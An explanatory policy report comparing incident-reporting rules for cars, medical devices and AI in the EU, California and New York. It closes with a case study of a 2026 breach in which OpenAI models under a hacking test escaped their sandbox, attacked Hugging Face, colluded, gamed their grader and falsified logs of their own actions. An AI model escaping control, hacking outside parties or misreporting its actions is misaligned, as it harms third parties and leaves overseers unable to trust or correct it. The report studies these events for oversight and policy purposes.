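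IIHS asked NHTSA to require every company to report its monthly mileage by location. NHTSA refused, saying the order was meant to give early warning of defects, not to allow "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. The agency can request mileage once it has opened an investigation, and it has also required mileage as part of a penalty. Tesla North's *NHTSA Slaps $1.5 Million Fine on Cruise for Crash Reporting Failure* (2024) lists miles travelled among the figures Cruise had to supply after its settlement.

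NHTSA's argument holds for a defect like Cruise's. One accurate account of a car dragging a pedestrian would have been enough to start an investigation, however many miles the company's cars had driven. The argument holds less well for a system that is slightly worse than its competitors at many things. Such a system produces a higher crash rate but no single shocking crash, and calculating the rate requires knowing the miles driven.

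### What the public can read

NHTSA publishes the reports every month as files anyone can download. They give the company, model, month, place and type of road, what the car hit, and how badly anyone was hurt. The agency removes personal details, the exact date and the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number.

Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three more items as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is designed to work), and the narrative. The agency keeps them secret until its chief counsel rules on the request. A company must bracket the specific words in the narrative that it considers confidential, and NHTSA instructs companies to keep their requests "narrowly tailored".

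Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla files about 85% of the industry's reports on driver assistance and redacts the narrative in 99.9% of them. It also withholds the software version and the answer on operating conditions in nearly all of them. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost no narratives. Tesla's large share of the reports does not by itself show that its cars are less safe, because, as Lambert acknowledges, Tesla owners probably drive more miles with driver assistance on than other companies' customers do.

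At least four of Tesla's large competitors publish their full narratives, which weakens the claim that a full narrative must contain trade secrets. Tesla would have a stronger defence if its narratives contained more technical detail than theirs, but outsiders cannot check that without reading Tesla's.

A readable narrative can change the meaning of a crash report. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report about a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas in September 2026. The coded fields describe a crash with a fixed object, a minor injury and a hospital visit, and researchers who had only those codes might well assume that the car had driven into a post. According to the narrative, the car drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour with two riders on board, one of whom claimed to have sought medical care.

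A redacted report can also leave out the most worrying part. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where a Tesla was standing still in a live traffic lane with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped. The software may have stopped the car for no good reason, the driver may have braked, or there may have been an earlier collision. Cruise's omission was also in the narrative of its report, so even a truthful account of the dragging could have stayed out of public view if Cruise had claimed confidentiality and NHTSA had accepted the claim.

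Reporters have partly worked around the redactions by matching Tesla's reports to police announcements. The reports still give the city, the month, the vehicle, the speed before the crash and the time in UTC, the international time standard. Suppose a report lists a fatal crash in Mesa, Arizona, in July at 03:40 UTC, which is 8:40 p.m. in Mesa. If the police announced that someone died in a Tesla at about that time one evening that July, and no other crash fits, the report and the announcement probably describe the same crash.

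Tesla's reported driver-assistance crashes reached a record 236 in July 2026, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). Four were fatal, and nobody had publicly linked those four to Autopilot or to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable assistance system. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more deaths in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

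Matching shows that the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash, but not whether it was on at the moment of impact, what it did, or which version of the software was running. It also works mainly for deaths, because local newspapers rarely cover injuries such as a broken wrist. Researchers therefore cannot use it to find out whether a software update made a particular kind of crash more common.

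NHTSA can still use the full reports to find defects, but the redactions stop everyone else from checking its work, including state governments, which license robotaxis. When transport departments in Virginia and Texas raised the problem, NHTSA explained that federal law bars it from giving confidential information to the states. IIHS asked the agency to forbid companies to redact whole narratives. NHTSA answered that it would keep reviewing what companies mark as confidential and release more where the law allows.

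### Failures that are not crashes

The order covers only incidents with a physical impact, so it excludes near misses. NHTSA's closing summary of its Cruise defect investigation gives a rough idea of how many. Cruise identified 1,113 reports of a conflict with a pedestrian. The car hit the pedestrian in five of these, and three people were injured. The order would have required reports of only those five. Many of the other conflicts may have been trivial, but some could have shown how the cars behaved around people before anyone was hurt.

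NHTSA again considered requiring reports of near misses in 2026, but decided against it because it would add to companies' workload. That objection is stronger for cars than for aviation, where pilots decide which events are worth reporting. A car's computer could flag thousands of sudden stops a day, and someone would have to decide which ones mattered.

A driverless car can do harm without crashing, for example by blocking a fire engine, but its operator does not have to report incidents that involve no crash. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the head of NHTSA told companies to fix a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles. NHTSA also reads complaints, police reports and news stories, which can reveal such problems that reports under the order miss. A week later,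 Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was preparing new safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

### AI in the FDA's device reports

Makers of medical devices, including software that reads scans, have had to report failures to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since the 1980s. A manufacturer has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act urgently to protect the public. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily through a programme called MedWatch.

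The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). On paper, the FDA's reporting threshold is better than NHTSA's because the malfunction rule covers some near misses. The March near miss with the hospital's X-ray model could qualify for reporting under that rule.

The FDA seems to receive few such reports. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen, Stern and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports in MAUDE on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. A handful of devices accounted for almost all of them. The remaining devices may have worked well, or hospitals may not have noticed their errors. The database cannot show which, because, as with cars, it does not record how often each device was used.

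The reports that do arrive often contain too little information to tell whether the AI was at fault. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat, Fong and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports on AI-enabled devices. They judged that 108 might involve the AI, but could not decide for another 148, just over a third of the total, because the reports lacked enough information. For example, a report that contains only the words "device failed" about an infusion pump with an AI feature could refer to an AI error or a cracked case.

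Lyell, Wang, Coiera and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, examined 266 events from 2015 to 2021. Problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor image, contributed to 82% of them. Only 7% of events arose from how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm. A test of the algorithm alone would miss both kinds of problem. The study included only events that somebody had noticed and reported, so it cannot show how common unnoticed errors are.

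### Why the forms miss gradual failure

A report form for a medical device has fields for what happened, the patient, the date, and what was wrong with the device. These fields suit failures caused by a broken part. If a pacemaker's battery dies, the reporter can fill in each one, and the manufacturer can examine the faulty battery.

The X-ray model can do harm without malfunctioning. Suppose its developer promises that it will catch 90% of collapsed lungs. Over a year it examines 1,000 patients who have one, 900 standing and 100 lying down, and catches 846 of the first group and 54 of the second. That adds up to 900, the promised 90%, but the model has missed 6% of the standing patients and 46% of those lying down.

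No single film shows this, because each of the 46 errors looks like an ordinary miss. The FDA's rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and a model expected to miss one case in ten has not obviously malfunctioned when it misses one. The pattern appears only when somebody counts the errors and correct results separately for each group of patients, and the form for reporting a single event has no place for those counts.

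Gradual loss of accuracy, called drift, raises the same difficulty. The hospital might buy a new scanner that produces slightly different images, and the model's detection rate might fall from 90% to 80% over several months, with no particular day on which the device failed. A doctor who sees two missed cases in a month instead of one will probably put it down to chance, and may be right. Babic and colleagues argue that MAUDE, which developed around conventional devices, has no good way to record changes like these.

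Fixing this would require routine data, like the mileage that IIHS requested, more than a better incident form. Hospitals or developers would have to compare the model's output with final diagnoses at regular intervals, split the results by patient group, and report when accuracy fell below an agreed level. This would cost money, and somebody would have to establish the correct diagnosis for films that no radiologist would otherwise check twice.

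The FDA has acknowledged the gap. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in everyday use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. The request did not change what manufacturers must report.

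## What the EU, California and New York require of AI developers

Regulators of cars and medical devices receive reports about AI only because it is part of a product they already oversee. The EU, California and New York have written reporting duties for AI itself. The EU's duties depend mainly on what a system is for, with a separate duty for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. The two states' duties depend on how much computing power was used to train a model, and cover only rare and extreme events. Neither state would require a report of the June death in the X-ray example.

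### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its main reporting duty falls on the "provider" of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, all listed in the Act's Annex III. They also include AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety law, such as medical devices.

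Providers must report "serious incidents". Under Article 3(49), these are incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Every item on the list is an outcome, so near misses don't count. Disruption has to be irreversible as well as serious, so a power cut that engineers fix within six hours may not qualify. The item on fundamental rights has no such qualifier, so on a literal reading a single unlawful rejection by hiring software could be a serious incident.

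Article 73 sets the deadlines. Suppose an employer discovers on 1 March 2028 that its CV-ranking software marks down applicants who have taken maternity leave. As the "deployer" (the organisation using the system), the employer must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the software was responsible, or that this is reasonably likely. The latest it can report is 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer became aware of the incident, which here is 16 March. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of EU law that harms people across several member states. A provider that doesn't yet know enough can send an incomplete report first.

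The report goes to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where the incident happened. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. That rule suits software well, because a developer can patch a system within hours and leave investigators with only the repaired version.

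The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a recall. It must also notify the European Commission and, if the incident concerns fundamental rights, the national bodies that protect them. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, and the Act does not require anyone to publish the reports or a summary of them. Each country sets its own penalties for providers that fail to report. The Commission lists early detection of risks and accountability among the aims of Article 73, so one reporting system has to serve two purposes that Wei and Heim found hard to combine.

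For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because makers already report deaths and injuries under EU device law. If the hospital were in the EU, the maker would report the June death to the device regulator. It might also have to report the March near miss, because the device rules, unlike the AI Act, cover incidents that "might have led" to a death.

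The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, the National Law Review reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still shows the old date for the reporting duty, but only providers of high-risk systems have to report, so in practice the duty most likely begins when the rules on those systems do. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in 2025. Before the postponement, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026.

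### General-purpose models in the EU

A separate duty already applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two state laws. Article 55 requires providers of these models to document serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Providers must report both "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

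"Without undue delay" leaves a lot of room. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025, sets exact limits for companies that sign it. They count from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) or a model copying itself out of the company's control;
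- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

Signatories must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Reports under the code should analyze the root cause as well as describe what happened. These rules are the closest of the AI rules described here to aviation's schedule of preliminary and final results. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55, but without fixed deadlines.

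The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendments also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The Commission has begun with requests for information, asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also summarises an open letter in which three policy groups, supported by members of the European Parliament and AI researchers, urge the EU to build the capacity to check what companies tell it, because the most demanding obligations rest on the companies' own declarations.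 The Cruise case supports their argument, since NHTSA learned of the dragging only by watching the video.

### The EU's military exclusion

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion depends only on the purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armed forces and intelligence agencies. If a company supplies target-selection software only to a defence ministry and the software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, neither the company nor the ministry has to report the error under the Act, even if people die.

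The exclusion does not cover civilian use of military systems. If a police force borrows the army's drone software to search for a missing child, that use falls under the Act. A company that sells the same product to an army and to border police must ensure that the product complies with the Act, although the army's use of it remains excluded. An army's use of a civilian system for targeting is also excluded.

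It is less clear how the exclusion affects general-purpose models, because the exclusion refers to AI systems, while Article 55 applies to the models underneath them. A developer whose model is on general sale probably still has to comply with Article 55 even if an army is a customer. It is uncertain whether the developer would have to report a failure that happened while the army was using the model, and it might never hear of one.

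### California

California's law has applied since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
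- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

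These thresholds are very high. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and sold them, the developer would not have to report the theft to California unless it led to an injury, whereas a company that has signed the EU code would have five days to report a serious theft. California would require no report even if the buyers used the model to steal $900 million, as long as nobody was hurt.

Deception is the only one of the four types of incident that can count before anyone is harmed. If a coding agent working inside the company turns off the log of its actions and writes false entries to cover the gap, the developer must first notice the false entries, then decide whether the incident demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the developer decides it doesn't, nobody outside the company will know about the incident.

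The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police. The Office of Emergency Services may therefore learn of the most urgent cases after other authorities do.

A report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but they don't have to. The office must review each report, but the Act does not require it to investigate or give it power to order a change to the model. The Act also gives it no power to demand logs, so the office has little means of checking a developer's account.

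The public cannot obtain the reports under the state's public-records law, but the office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. CalMatters (2025) reports that legislators may receive versions that leave out what companies describe as trade secrets. The Act does not create a safety privilege, the protection that keeps statements to a safety investigation out of court, so someone suing the developer might still obtain its report through the courts.

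The office must also produce an annual summary with "anonymized and aggregated" information, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Anonymity will be difficult because very few companies train models of this size, so readers may guess whose incident it was if the summary describes it in useful detail. Other developers will learn little from a summary that gives only totals.

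Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only a "large" one, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, faces a penalty for failing to. A well-funded start-up with few sales could leave an incident unreported without risking a fine under the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

California also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. These rules might reveal incidents that management would rather not report. They do less for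 an engineer who wants to admit her own mistake, a kind of report that aviation's just culture protects.

The Act's exceptions for military use are narrower than the EU's. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A lawful American strike planned with a frontier model would therefore not count as a catastrophic risk. That first exception does not cover the other two kinds of incident that involve injury, so a developer might still have to report a fatal loss of control during federal work, unless doing so strictly conflicted with its contract.

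### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, after lawmakers rewrote it to resemble California's law. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) uses the same four kinds of incident as California's law and the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. It applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

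New York's rules differ from California's mainly in how quickly developers must report. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

Under the second starting point, New York's deadline can pass while a company is still investigating. Suppose an engineer finds the coding agent's false log entries at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, and they are clear enough to support a reasonable belief that the incident qualifies. The company's internal review confirms this on 15 March. New York's deadline is 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. California counts from "discovering" the incident, a term the law does not define. The deadline there is 16 March if the engineer's find was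 the discovery, but the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the review ended, which would give it until 30 March.

Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Like its Californian counterpart, DIGIT must review reports but has no express duty to investigate them. However, it can write further rules, including ones that require information after an incident, and could use them to ask developers what caused the failure and what they changed.

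In September, Spangler (2026) reported the first full-time hire at New York's new AI oversight office in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. On 10 November, DIGIT opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The developers share the cost of running the oversight system. A week after the portal opened, the attorney general announced an enforcement unit that will also investigate potential harms from AI, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

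New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, smaller frontier developers must report but do not face these penalties. The Act has no whistleblower section.

Reports submitted to DIGIT are exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law, even after DIGIT shares them with other government bodies, which it may do at its discretion. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending the reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. DIGIT's first annual report is due in 2028 and will include anonymised totals and any changes to the law that DIGIT recommends.

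If an equivalent federal standard exists, California and New York can accept compliance with it in place of their own reporting rules, though New York would still require a copy of each report. Accepting a federal standard would reduce duplication, which is a concern for developers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, points out that the 72-hour limit gives them another state standard to meet.

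### The dispute over covering only frontier developers

Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's law covers the wrong set of companies. They say a threshold based on computing power cannot account for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves. The damage an agent can do depends on how independently it acts, where it is deployed and what tools it can use, so they would base the reporting duty on those criteria.

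A small firm might download an open model, one whose weights anyone can copy, and use it to build an agent that manages clinics' appointments. If the agent wrongly deleted a week of urgent referrals and a patient died, neither California nor New York would require anyone to report it. This is because the model, which took 10^25 operations to train, falls below the threshold, and the firm did not train a frontier model.

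Training the model with 10^26 operations would make its developer a frontier developer, but this would not help much because the agent runs on the firm's computers, where the developer cannot see what it does. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties along the whole supply chain, from the developer to the business that runs the agent. Hochul recognised part of the problem in her signing memo for the first version. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a passage from the memo that would let developers describe the limits of their knowledge when an outsider had modified their model. The reporting section of the final version has no such clause.

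Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm changed its strategy as it spread, and it is good evidence that a model behind the frontier can be dangerous. Matias and Zhang also cite figures showing hundreds of thousands of agent tools in circulation by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments, and most of those could do things like browse the web or control a computer. The download figures measure how widely people use agents but not how often the agents do harm, and without a reporting duty nobody is collecting that number. Part of Matias and Zhang's account of the Act, such as its requirement for regular audits, doesn't match the final text, but the final text keeps the threshold they criticise.

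California's legislators wrote in the bill that they kept the law narrow to get warning of serious risks from the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies. They also acknowledged that less advanced models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law. Hochul said the first version of New York's law would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

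A threshold based on computing power has the serious advantage of being specific. A company can estimate before training how much computing power it will use, and so knows whether the law will apply, but it cannot know how much autonomy its customers will give the model or what tools they will connect to it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether companies can tell beforehand that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it. Companies would struggle to tell beforehand whether they met Matias and Zhang's criteria. The computing threshold, however, becomes a worse guide to danger as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power.

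A narrow law also suits a small office like DIGIT, which could not read reports of every mistake by hundreds of thousands of agents. A high reporting threshold would address this problem, even if legislators required more organizations to report. Requiring businesses to report deaths and serious injuries involving their agents would probably produce far fewer reports than requiring them to report every malfunction. The EU already places a reporting duty on deployers of high-risk systems, whatever the size of the model. That duty would still miss many agents, because an agent that books appointments or pays invoices may not fall under any listed high-risk use.

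Reports from deployers would not solve the problem alone. The clinics' software firm could report that referrals had vanished, but it might not know whether the model, its own code or a receptionist's instruction was the cause. Matias and Zhang also warn that no standards exist for reporting or analysing AI incidents. Without a common format, a developer who received 50 reports from 50 firms could easily miss that they described the same fault.

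### The rules side by side

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Most likely 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Duty since August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Providers; deployers must alert them and the authorities | Providers; presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Same as California |
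| What they report | Death, serious harm, irreversible infrastructure disruption, rights breaches | Serious incidents; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same four kinds |
| Deadline | 15 days; ten for a death; two for infrastructure or widespread breaches | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
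| Deadline runs from | Awareness of the incident | Awareness that the model was involved (code) | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief |
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority if danger is imminent | DIGIT; another suitable authority if danger is imminent |
| Recipient's role | Must act within seven days and notify the Commission | May demand information, evaluate the model or restrict it | Must review; may share with government | Must review; may share with government and write further rules |
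| What the public sees | No required publication | No required publication | No individual reports; annual summary from 2027 | No individual reports; annual summary from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | Set by each country | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only |

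## The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability left their test environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had told them to attack an outside company. OpenAI disclosed the breach to the public and to the EU's AI Office. California officials said their state's law did not require a report, and lawyers disagree about whether EU law did.

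### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. Most of the dates in the table come from an OpenAI technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to the hacking test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that the models have taken control of an internal service. OpenAI makes repairs and resumes testing on 7 July. |
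| 11–13 July | The models compromise part of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion by an AI agent. It does not know whose agent it was. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the intrusion affected its data. |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face. |
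| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports. |

An even earlier warning came in late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw a model exchanging messages with others and using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the significance of those messages.

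Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous AI system carried out the whole attack. The company also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* reports that Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events and suspected a leading AI lab, but could not identify the model responsible. It therefore could not warn the developer.

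OpenAI published its account in stages. Its first post (OpenAI, 2026) gave preliminary findings on 21 July. A week later the company added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and that it was notifying the owners of affected services. In its August report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The report also has a lesson for other developers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, and may have reinforced the habit.

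According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI also reported the breach to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient.

### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at the company's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out their terms and findings.

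OpenAI chose the period the investigators would examine, 26 June to 13 July. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the models' behaviour, which left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, and how well the company investigated and repaired it. The investigators therefore did not assess whether staff should have stopped the test on 27 June. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a description of the terms. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

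OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of the models' actions and reasoning. After they pointed out gaps, it invited them back and brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search the company's systems themselves. There was so much text that they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

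METR concluded that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scorer. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. The investigators found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all small trials that were easy to spot.

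METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI for the analysis. It also acknowledges that the investigators knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced how they drafted and redacted it, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about discouraging future invitations.

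### Why California did not require a report

California's four kinds of critical safety incident also appear in New York's law and in an Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares these four kinds with what was known about the breach in July.

Three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe. The models had arguably escaped OpenAI's control, but nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. That leaves the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. An incident must meet all three of its conditions to qualify.

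The first is the deception itself. Arnold and Llerena could not tell in July whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's discovery of falsified records strengthens the case that they had. However, OpenAI says that the models were trying to fool automated graders and that it found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. A company could argue that an automated grader is neither a control nor a monitor.

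The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a sealed environment, and nothing suggests it was trying to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

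Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest requirement to satisfy. The breach fell far short of the casualties or damage that the law treats as catastrophic. But the law requires only a materially increased risk, and its definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions models that evade their developer's control or carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. The models in this breach did both, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot".

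The state took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The office later said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Sixteen days after the hearing, METR published its evidence of falsified records, which might have made it harder to decide whether the hack met the threshold.

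California would have learned very little from a mandatory report in this case. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its deadline in California would have been 4 August, and the law requires only a few basic facts. OpenAI published more than that on 21 July. The reporting threshold matters more for incidents that a developer would rather not disclose. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

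### The dispute over EU law

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the AI Act required OpenAI to report this breach but may not require developers to report future incidents. Both claims could be true because of two weaknesses in the law.

Fischer and Presta point out that the breach arguably caused none of the harms listed in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said in guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance is not binding, so a company that followed only the text of the Act might not report a breach like this one.

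The voluntary code of practice is clearer because it explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches. If this breach qualified and the five-day limit ran from 20 July, a signatory would have had until 25 July to report it.

The other weakness is an exclusion for research. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European policy think tank cep, notes that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It argues that the affected model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. If that reading is right, the Act's reporting duty did not apply, however serious the breach was.

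The facts only partly fit this argument. The unreleased model did most of the damage, but METR attributes about 5% of the agents involved to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, and a test of that model is hard to describe as research before release. The exclusion would be a much better defence if the unreleased model had acted alone, even though Hugging Face would have suffered nearly the same attack.

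The Commission told MLex (2026) in September that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, so internal testing may not always be exempt. It said it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, replied that this did not give enough legal certainty. He has a point, because a developer has to decide within days whether to report, long before the Commission could rule on its case.

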